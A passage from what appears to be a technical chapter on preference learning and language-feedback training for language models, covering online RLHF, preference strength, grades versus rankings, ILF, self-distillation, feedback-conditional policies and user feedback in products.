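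With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels it would match offline RLHF with a billion. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they used.

The experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. The model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and its choices included random errors of exactly the kind that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The same reward model also evaluated the final policies. The simulation leaves out human habits and lapses of attention, so the tenfold reduction in labels may be smaller with real raters. The method saves labels rather than computation, since the policy generates sixteen answers for every labeled pair.

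During online training, performance also collapsed after a certain number of batches unless the researchers lowered the learning rate or returned to an earlier version of the policy, and both remedies reduced performance. They solved this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, including the signals for losing answers. Two equally good answers then give a small positive signal instead of zero, so both become slightly more probable, though the policy still learns nothing about which is better.

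Earlier work with labels from people also favours online training, though less cleanly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on Nvidia's preference data by several methods. They tested the resulting models on Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The original model scored 55.7. Direct preference optimization, which used a fixed set of labelled pairs, lowered the score to about 53. One online method raised it to 58.6, and another, REINFORCE, raised it to 85.0. REINFORCE scored each of four answers against the average of the other three, so equal scores again gave no signal.

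Several things besides online updating may have contributed to that difference. The online methods used a reward model that had also learned from grades, while direct preference optimization used only the preference labels. The REINFORCE policy's answers were also almost 50% longer. The policy kept a clear lead on a test that corrects for length, but GPT-4 Turbo was the judge there too.

### Recording the strength of a preference

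Raters can say how much better an answer is at little extra cost. In the Nvidia data, three to five people compared each pair and chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which count as a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using $m$ when the chosen answer leads by $\Delta r$ points:

$$\text{margin loss} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r - m) \qquad\qquad \text{scaled loss} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta r)$$

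The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama-2-Chat, requires a larger lead for a stronger preference. The scaled loss only gives the pair more weight, as if it occurred $m$ times in the data. If an answer judged "much better" leads by one point, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. When the lead reaches four points, the scaled loss falls to 0.05, but the margin loss is still 0.31.

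On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons for testing reward models, the models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, while the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. The differences are small and come from a single base model, but they suggest that it is better to give strongly preferred pairs more weight in training than to require a fixed gap between their scores.

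Developers also have to decide what to do with ties. Wang and colleagues left out the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero because they considered such labels unreliable. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how Nakano and colleagues instead kept tied pairs and trained the reward model to give both answers an equal chance of being preferred, which retains the information that the two are close in quality.

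Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, without a record of how strong each preference is, no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can guarantee finding the best model. Suppose Model 1 gets the closure of the pool right but writes a dull birthday poem, and Model 2 writes a good poem but gets the closure wrong. The labels record one win for each. A developer who cares most about facts would want Model 1, and one who cares most about poems would want Model 2. Both would give the same labels, so no algorithm that uses only those labels can satisfy both developers.

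The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often raters choose each answer, but that rate is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice. The two rates are almost identical because both differences are easy to see, although the second matters far more.

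In one study, researchers asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. Labellers estimated that this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so a labeller could say directly which model was better overall. Training on the amounts favoured the model that the labeller preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the comparisons. The labellers didn't have to spend any money, and what people say they would pay can differ from what they really would.

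Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full data, with and without the amounts. On new pairs, the two versions chose the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). When each pair was weighted by the amount at stake, they scored 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the version trained on amounts did worse (55.6% against 66.7%). Training on the strength of preferences thus moved the model's mistakes to pairs where they mattered less, but didn't make it right more often.

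### Grades compared with rankings

Lambert notes that developers usually train on rankings and at most keep grades as additional data. One reason to be cautious about grades is that they often conflict with rankings of the same answers.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people grade 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and had others compare the same answers in 500 pairs. They then checked whether the answer that won each comparison also had the better grade. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, mostly because one method produced a tie and the other didn't. They favored opposite answers in only about 14% of all pairs. Even so, agreement was only a little better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.11 on their figures.

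The researchers also collected grades for two answers shown together. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the answers ranked differently than when they were graded separately. Raters used the same seven-point scale both times, so the scale can't explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they compare answers.

Some of this inconsistency comes from ordinary disagreement between people. Thirteen people gave the single grades and thirteen others made the comparisons, so differences between people are mixed with differences between methods. People who used the same method also disagreed. A fourth rater's choice matched the majority of three others in only 62.7% of comparisons, counting half a match when only one side declared a tie.

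Wang and colleagues had the same annotators look at both answers, grade each from 1 to 5 and then state a preference. The difference in helpfulness grades correlated with the preference at 0.90, a much closer match than the results of Bansal and colleagues would suggest. Much of this agreement probably arose because annotators saw both answers while grading and wanted their grades and preferences to be consistent. Comparisons still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness grade.

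In the closest recent test of the two methods, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. The same five experts graded and compared the paintings in each category. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 0 when the experts' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from grades. The comparisons required about twelve times as many judgements, but they still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. Comparisons gave no common scale across categories, but paintings whose grades the experts agreed on could serve as fixed points for one.

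Grading also makes model judges harder to sway. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, the additions that changed 35% of pairwise verdicts changed only 9% when the judges graded each answer separately. Showing two answers side by side draws attention to any difference between them, relevant or not. On answers of equal quality, the judges gave identical grades at least 84% of the time but declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. However, grades are robust partly because they are coarse, and a judge that gives most answers the same grade will also miss real differences.

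*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, shows the same trade-off in newer models. Qwen3-235B ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly when it ranked a whole list of answers and 58.1% when it graded them one by one. But its rankings stayed consistent across rewordings of the prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 40% for its grades. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters matched the accuracy of the rankings and was consistent 58% of the time.

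Whether people evaluate answers by grading or comparing them also affects which kind of training appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on grades from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with answers from a reference model, training on rankings raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on grades by 5.3. When people graded the answers instead, rankings raised it by 4.3 points and grades by 5.0. Each kind of training did better in the evaluation that resembled it, so evaluating by comparisons alone would exaggerate the advantage of rankings.

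Grades and rankings may work best together. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on helpfulness grades alone, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and another on preference rankings with the scaled loss, which scored 92.7. A reward model trained first on the grades and then on the rankings scored 93.7.

### Preferences with an unstated criterion

Raters sometimes disagree because they have different purposes. Suppose answer B had given the right length for the closure. A swimmer who wants to know when the pool reopens might still prefer the shorter answer A, while a reporter who covers the council might prefer B for its account of the vote. If half the raters think like the swimmer and half like the reporter, the Bradley-Terry model will give both answers the same score, which matches neither group's preference.

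*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that fitting one such model treats differences between users as noise around a ranking they all share. It cites a result by Gölz and colleagues that data with only one comparison per user is not enough to recover the average value the users place on an answer.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose splitting the problem in two. The reward model first settles on a context, such as who is asking and why, and then judges the answers in that context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in the right context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model assumes. Then

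$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the context. The second is the additional error from inferring the wrong context. If a model is accurate when given the context, the remaining error comes mainly from the second term, and the rater could reduce it by stating the purpose in a sentence.

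To measure the first kind of error, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which changing the criterion reverses the preference. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer is better if judged on nutritional and historical fact, and the other if judged on the effect on the food industry. Without the criterion, every model they tested was right about half the time, as the design ensures. When given the criterion, existing models were right 68–93% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on similar examples was right 98.5% of the time. The researchers had chosen examples that would be easy to judge once the criterion was known, and people who checked 100 of them agreed with 97%.

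However, models don't always follow a criterion they receive. Pitis and colleagues told the model judges to rate poor answers higher, which should have reversed their verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the original preference in 70% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39%.

Rankings can reveal an unstated criterion if enough of them come from the same person. Researchers invented five users with different backgrounds and had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs of responses as each user would. They then gave it some of each user's labels and asked it to describe the user. With no description, their reward model predicted 53% of the users' other preferences. A description based on two labels raised this to 64%, and one based on 32 labels raised it to 76%, close to the 80% achieved with the true description. The invented users' tastes were probably more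 consistent than a real person's. GPT-4 Turbo could infer these tastes only because the researchers kept each user's labels together, whereas a standard reward model pools them with everyone else's.

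## Training on comments that say what to change

Rankings and grades can't help a policy that writes "three years" in every summary of the pool story, because it never produces a correct one to select. A rater who comments "The closure lasts eighteen months, not three years" supplies the correct figure. But training adjusts weights towards a target text or a higher score, and a comment is neither. One solution is to have a model rewrite the summary with the comment in its prompt, then train the policy on the rewrite. This works only if the model can act on the comment.

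### Acting on comments without training

Nie and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, using mathematical functions for which they could calculate perfect feedback. The models had to find the two inputs that minimise a hidden function. One of the four functions was the Booth function,

$$J(x_1,x_2) = (x_1+2x_2-7)^2+(2x_1+x_2-5)^2$$

which reaches its minimum of 0 at (1, 3). If a model guesses (3, 3), the value is 20. In the simplest version of the test, the model saw only the values of its guesses. In another, it also learned which input to change, here the first. In the most informative version it received the gradient, which at (3, 3) shows that lowering either input would help and that lowering the first would help slightly more. Even this is less informative than a correction, since the second input already has its final value of 3.

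Each model had ten guesses per trial, and the researchers averaged ten trials. With values alone, GPT-4 moved from its earlier guesses toward lower values, but GPT-3.5 often missed the minimum. Both models searched better with the additional feedback, and their final guesses were about as close to the minimum as those of ordinary gradient descent. GPT-4's final guesses were farther from the minimum than GPT-3.5's, perhaps because the models chose their own step sizes and had only ten steps.

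Models could also work out some of the direction from scores. When the researchers asked a model to look at its past guesses and suggest what to change, its suggestions led to better results than scores alone, but worse results than the true gradient.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, made a similar comparison with newer models and ordinary text. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in OpenAI's o3's answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, the altered answer omits the condition from a database command, which then deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote three comments on each altered answer: that it was wrong, what was wrong, and how to fix it. Two models then revised the answers, given one of these comments or none.

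| Comment | Errors repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a verdict alone helped, because a model told that an answer is wrong can look for the error itself. For the smaller model, adding an explanation of how to fix the error helped about as much as the verdict and the description of the error had together. Gemini could fix most errors without any comment, but it had also inserted them, which may have made them unusually easy for it to find.

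### Fine-tuning on refinements

These experiments don't change the model's weights, so the comment doesn't help the next user who asks for a summary. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) introduced imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), a way to keep the improvement.

The policy first writes a summary $x_0$ of a text $c$, and a rater comments on its most important fault. A refining model receives the text, the summary and the comment, and writes five refinements. A scoring model then answers a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether it incorporates the comment, and the score is

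$$R = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring refinement $x_1^*$ by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_1^*\mid c)\big]$$

The prompt no longer includes the comment or the first summary at this point, so the policy must learn to write "eighteen months" from the news story alone.

Scheurer and colleagues derive this objective from an ideal policy that gives each summary a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. They can't sample from this policy, so they use refinements instead and treat each as equally likely to have been drawn. They then let $\beta$ grow without limit, so that only the best refinement counts.

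At the time, only the largest models could do the refining. When the researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 8.2% of the time, and smaller models did so less than 2% of the time.

In the main experiment, annotators compared two summaries of each of 5,000 Reddit posts, commented on a third and wrote an ideal one themselves. Evaluators then compared the trained models' summaries of new posts with summaries written by people, and preferred the ILF model's summary 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the annotators' own summaries and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on the first, uncorrected summaries. The comments and refinements therefore added about four percentage points over fine-tuning on the uncorrected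 summaries. Each of the three rates has a standard error of 1.7 points.

GPT-3 learned more from machine-written refinements than from summaries written by people, even though the people's summaries were better. The refinements were easier for GPT-3 to predict, and Scheurer and colleagues suggest that it could therefore imitate them more closely.

The preference labels from the same posts did better than the comments. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries, and the chosen summaries beat those from every fine-tuned model. This method requires generating 64 summaries for each one the user sees. When the ILF model wrote the 64 candidates, evaluators preferred the chosen summary to a human one 50.8% of the time, so the comments and the labels seem to have taught partly different things.

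Evaluators preferred a refinement to the first summary 59.4% of the time when the refining model had no comment, and 63.9% when it had one. Selecting the best of five refinements raised the rate to 69.1%. But in a separate test, the longest refinement beat a randomly chosen one 65.0% of the time, while the scoring model's choice did so 56.0% of the time. Some of the improvement that evaluators saw may therefore have come from longer summaries.

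### Training the model to do without the comment

ILF trains the policy to imitate the refinement that a scoring model rates highest, without measuring how much better that refinement is than the policy's usual output. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead combines comments with a numerical reward. The policy answers a prompt $x_0$ with a first attempt $y_0$, receives a comment $c_0$ and writes a second attempt $y_1$. The policy receives no comment at test time, so only the first attempt matters.

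The obvious approach is to reward both attempts. However, the policy can then earn more by getting better at following comments, without improving its first attempts. The method that Song and colleagues call self-distillation trains the policy to give the second attempt straight away. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1)-b_0)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1\mid x_0)\big]$$

where $R(y_1)$ is the reward for the second attempt and $b_0$ is the average reward of the group's first attempts.

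Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the pool story that all say "three years" and earn a reward of 0. After the comments, all four second attempts say "eighteen months" and earn 1. If the developer compared the second attempts with their own average, as in GRPO, every advantage would be 0. Comparing them with the first attempts instead gives each an advantage of 1, so the update makes "eighteen months" more probable in response to the original prompt. Rankings of the first four summaries could not do this.

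The policy wrote the second attempts with the comment in its prompt, so they are not typical of what it would write without the comment. An exact correction would multiply each update by $\pi(y_1\mid x_0)/\pi(y_1\mid x_1)$, where $y_1$ is the second attempt, $x_0$ is the original prompt, and $x_1$ is that prompt with the first attempt and the comment added. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less probable without the comment, this ratio is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Small differences per token can make the ratio vary enormously between answers, which makes training unstable.

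The exact correction would also give the same average gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts. When the policy almost never succeeds unaided, that gradient is close to zero. Song and colleagues left out the correction, accepted the resulting bias and got better results.

In their other method, feedback modelling, the policy learns to predict the comment on its own answer. This adds the loss

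$$-\lambda\log\pi(c_0\mid x_0,y_0)$$

to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. Predicting "The closure lasts eighteen months, not three years" doesn't train the policy to write a better summary directly. But it does require the policy to represent what was wrong, and a failed attempt now provides a whole sentence of training signal instead of a zero. In the researchers' simplified analysis, learning from reward alone when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed takes about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even one component of the gradient reliably.

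Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using comments from the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table shows accuracy on first attempts without comments, except in the LitBench row, which shows a model judge's scores for stories out of ten. Both mathematics rows come from the same training set, DeepMath.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
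|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are largest on two of the puzzles, where the test problems resemble the training problems, and much smaller in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, rewarding both attempts produced nearly all of the gain by itself, so first attempts sometimes improve without a special method.

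The content of the comments also mattered. When the researchers replaced each comment with a statement of whether the previous answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both tasks. A policy trained to predict comments could also write its own comments at test time and use them to revise its answers, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

### Pairing answers with the comments they received

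A developer can also train on comments without asking any model to revise an answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the comment $c$ before the prompt $x$ and train the policy to produce the answer $o$ that earned it:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,c)\big]$$

The result is a feedback-conditional policy. After training, the user puts a favourable comment before a new prompt, and the policy writes an answer likely to deserve it. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy for a favourable comment $c^+$ satisfies

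$$P(o\mid x,c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)\;p(c^+\mid x,o)$$

Suppose the original policy gets the closure right in 25% of its summaries. Readers call 80% of the correct summaries and 10% of the wrong ones "accurate and clear". With that comment in the prompt, the ideal policy would be right $0.2/(0.2+0.075)$, or 73%, of the time. If the original policy were never right, the formula would give zero.

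Here, unlike in ILF, the correction "eighteen months, not three years" comes before the faulty summary during training. The model learns to associate that summary with that complaint, so the comment is in effect a very detailed label. Luo and colleagues hope the model can use its knowledge of language to combine such labels. For example, if one answer is described as correct but redundant and another as compact but full of typos, the model might learn to write one that is both correct and compact.

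The policy learns to respond to the comments. On MATH500, it solved 68.5% of problems after a fully positive comment and 17.1% after a fully negative one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after the positive comment.

Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and had GPT-5-nano write the comments. After the first stage of training, the policy averaged 28.8% on five mathematics tests. The base model scored 27.0%, and a model fine-tuned only on its own correct answers scored 30.4%. In an online stage, the policy wrote new answers in response to favourable comments, received fresh comments on them and trained on the new pairs. This raised its average to 38.7%. Training with GRPO on numerical scores from GPT-5-nano gave 38.4%. On general reasoning tests, the policy scored 47.8% and the best baseline scored 47.5%.

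Comments therefore did as well as scores from the same model, but hardly better. Despite the paper's title, the researchers also used correctness and scores to prepare the data. They discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, chose one right and one wrong answer for each remaining prompt, and used the scores to find favourable comments.

Training on the policy's own answers also created a feedback loop when the comments praised brevity. The policy wrote shorter answers, these drew more praise for being concise, and its next answers were shorter still. Training became unstable, and the researchers had to remove comments about length.

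The same experiment included critique fine-tuning, in which a model learns only to write critiques of answers. The resulting model scored 9.1%, far below the base model. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the brevity of their comments, which were much less detailed than the critiques normally used in critique fine-tuning. Song and colleagues had success with feedback modelling, but they kept rewarding correct answers while the policy learned to predict comments.

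| Method | What the policy learns to write | What the prompt contains | What else guides training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | The best refinement | The task | A model's score for each refinement |
| Self-distillation | The second attempt | The task | A reward for the second attempt |
| Feedback modelling | The comment | The task and the first attempt | A reward for both attempts |
| Feedback-conditional policy | The original answer | The comment and the task | Correctness and scores, when selecting data |

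### Edits as comments already carried out

If the rater edits the summary instead of commenting on it, no model has to interpret a comment. The developer can fine-tune the policy on the edited version, as with an ILF refinement, or treat the original and edited versions as a ranked pair.

A ranked pair makes good use of a small edit. Direct preference optimization increases the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, and each log-probability is a sum over tokens:

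$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_t\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

If a rater changes only "three years" to "eighteen months" in answer B, as in the earlier example, the first fifteen words, up to "shut the public pool for", stay the same, so their terms cancel exactly and don't affect the update. The two changed words account for most of the remaining difference. The last sentence, about the roof, is also unchanged but follows different text, so its terms may not cancel completely. If the pair were A and B instead, nothing would cancel, because the two summaries differ from the first word.

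Edits also help a reward model separate features that normally occur together. In the earlier example, accurate summaries were always ten words longer, so the labels couldn't show whether raters cared about accuracy or length. An edit that corrects a figure without changing the length isolates the effect of accuracy. Developers would still need other pairs to measure how much length matters.

Edits also show less about how strong a preference is than rankings do. Disagreement between raters indicates how close two answers are, but an edited version is always labeled as better than the original. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on such pairs would keep widening the gap between their scores, whether the edit corrected a dangerous instruction or moved a comma.

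### What a comment has to be worth

Writing a comment takes longer than recording a ranking, so a fair test would give both the same budget. Scheurer and colleagues instead collected a comparison, a comment and a written summary for each post, which equalises the number of posts but not the cost. They report only a total cost of $40,000 for all the data and the human evaluations.

Suppose raters cost $30 an hour and take one and a half minutes to rank two summaries or four minutes to comment on one. A ranking then costs $0.75 and a comment $2.00, so a comment is worth its extra cost if the model learns at least as much from it as from about 2.7 rankings.

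The break-even point rises if the developer chooses the pairs well. In the simulation by Asghari and colleagues, careful selection and online updates made each ranking about ten times as useful, so a comment would have to be worth about 27 ordinary rankings to break even.

Some comments are also wasted, because the model would have repaired the fault anyway or fails to repair it even with the comment. In the experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, refinements addressed the main fault 30.8% of the time without a comment and 49.6% with one. That is about 19 additional repairs per 100 comments, so at $2.00 per comment, each additional repair would cost $10.64. The same calculation can be applied to the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted.

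| Refining model | Repaired without a comment | Repaired with a comment | Cost of each additional repair | Rankings for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 30.8% | 49.6% | $10.64 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | $6.33 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | $21.51 | 29 |

The faults in the first row came from real summaries and those in the other rows were artificial, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. But they do show that comments can become poor value when a model is good at finding its own mistakes. Gemini's repairs are the most expensive because it needs comments least.

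The developer could save money by letting the model revise its answers first and paying for comments only on those that are still wrong. Gemini failed to repair about 274 of the 2,000 altered answers without help, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 205 answers that it repaired only with a comment. So about three quarters of the comments would lead to a repair, and each repair would cost about $2.70, less than the price of four rankings. The developer would also have to pay to find the answers that are still wrong.

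The prices in the table are for better training examples, not for a better policy. If a policy never gets the closure right, one good comment may be worth even the highest of these prices, because no number of rankings could replace it.

### Correct comments that models ignore

The repair rates in the table are below 100% even when the comment explains exactly what to do. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this failure under nearly ideal conditions. They gave models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a comment. It was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the comment but left explanations of the intermediate steps.

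Llama 4 Maverick did much better with detailed comments than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. With the comments, it eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, 26.7 percentage points more than without them. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it reached 96.5% with the comments and 85.9% without them. The gain was smaller on GPQA because the higher score without comments left less room for improvement.

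Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models remained 15–25% below the accuracy they could have reached on AIME by using all the accurate comments, and 3–8% below it on GPQA. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that the two Claude models never solved on four tests. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to the model not using a clear and accurate comment, and most of the rest to faulty comments. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample.

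The researchers found no satisfactory explanation. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no more resistant to comments. Familiar subjects and longer solutions made no consistent difference either, and different models got stuck on different problems. It helped to generate 25 answers at a time and discard any that had already proved wrong, but this didn't close the gap.

The 95.6% repair rate for Gemini 3 Flash suggests that newer models use comments better. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues let the comment state the fix, whereas Jiang, Zhang and colleagues hid the answer, so the two results don't measure the same skill. Song and colleagues also trained models to revise better after a comment by rewarding both attempts, even where the first attempts hardly improved.

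Ignored comments do the most harm in ILF. If all five refinements still say "three years", the best of them becomes a training target, and training reinforces the mistake. In self-distillation, a second attempt that is still wrong earns no reward and can't become more probable, as long as the reward detects the error. A feedback-conditional policy avoids the problem because its training doesn't require revisions.

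### Wrong comments and borrowed ability

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on complete critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

ILF has little protection against this. If a rater wrongly says that the pool will close for two years, the refining model can add the error to the text, and the scoring model will rate the refinement highly for incorporating the comment. Fine-tuning then teaches the policy the false figure. In self-distillation, a reward that checks the answer independently would prevent this, but in feedback modelling the policy would still learn to predict the false comment.

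A feedback-conditional policy does worse the more often wrong answers receive praise. In the earlier example, readers called 10% of the wrong summaries "accurate and clear", and the ideal policy was right 73% of the time. If they praised 40% of the wrong summaries, it would be right only 40% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore require comments that are not deceptive, though they need not be detailed. The policy's average math score was 2.5 points lower when GPT-5-nano imitated the vaguer comments of ordinary users than when it imitated a professional reviewer.

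If a more capable model writes the comments or the refinements, the model being trained may improve by imitating it rather than because of the comments. In the work by Scheurer and colleagues, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the first summaries and the refinements, and the researchers trained the original GPT-3 on them. The original GPT-3 learned a good deal from the uncorrected summaries alone, so the relevant gain is the four points from 27.3% with those summaries to 31.3% with the refinements.

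In Song and colleagues' experiment, the comments came from a model with nearly thirty times as many parameters as the policy. Their test with feedback on correctness alone shows that the content of the comments mattered, but a critic that can solve the puzzle may be passing on parts of the solution. Training the policy directly on the larger model's answers would show how much of the gain comes from imitation. Luo and colleagues' control is better in one respect because GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments and the scores for GRPO. The two methods nearly tied in that comparison, though in Luo and colleagues' method the policy never carries out the corrections.

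The choice of judge can also hide a gain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare Gemini 3 Flash's revisions with and without comments. It preferred the revision made without a comment in 37.8% of cases and the one made with a comment in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with a comment fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. When the weaker Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, the judge chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of such cases.

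The researchers conclude that models have trouble recognising repairs they couldn't make themselves. Revisions made without comments also contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favour. A comparison that relies on a judge no stronger than the policy may therefore undervalue comments where the policy needed them most.

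## Praise and complaints from users

Paid raters comment on a model's answers because a developer asks them to. Far more users react to a deployed model's answers, but they do so mostly to get a task done. Their reactions reach the developer through the buttons beside an answer and through the user's next message.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which asked for feedback. They usually offered a thumbs up or down, often followed by a list of preset reasons, a text box or both. Nearly all of these products invited complaints, but fewer invited praise or asked for details about it. A thumb alone doesn't show what to change. A preset reason such as "inaccurate" identifies the kind of fault, and a text box can hold anything from an insult to a full correction.

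Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort follow-up messages into five kinds, one of praise and four of complaint. Answer B, which gave the wrong length for the pool's closure, could receive any of the five.

| Kind of message | Example | Actionable? |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | No |
| Rephrasing | "Summarise the story again, with the right dates" | Partly, if the new request adds something |
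| Error pointed out | "That's wrong" | No, unless it names the fault |
| Error corrected | "It closes for eighteen months, not three years" | Yes |
| Request for clarification | "When does the work start?" | Yes, if the answer should have included this |

A message that says what to change may still ask for something that doesn't suit other users. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Gemini 3 Flash judged that 47.9% of the real complaints collected for the paper should apply to all users who ask the same question. A person who checked 165 of these verdicts agreed with 86.1% of them.

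### How often users react

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two sets of chat logs. LMSYS came from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly test models, and WildChat came from a free service whose users shared their conversations in return. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Users rarely praised the model but often complained, especially late in a conversation. From the fifth user message on, 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat contained feedback.

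These conversations are not typical, because the ones from LMSYS belonged to a collection in which annotators had already found feedback, and every WildChat conversation in the sample had at least two user messages. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower figure from WildFeedback, a dataset whose developers automatically searched about a million ChatGPT conversations and found feedback in just under 4% of them.

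Automatic searches also miss a lot of feedback. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed well on whether each message was praise, a complaint or neither (kappa 0.74). But when Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to do the labelling, it found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Liu and colleagues used this detector for all their larger experiments.

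### Who leaves feedback, and for what

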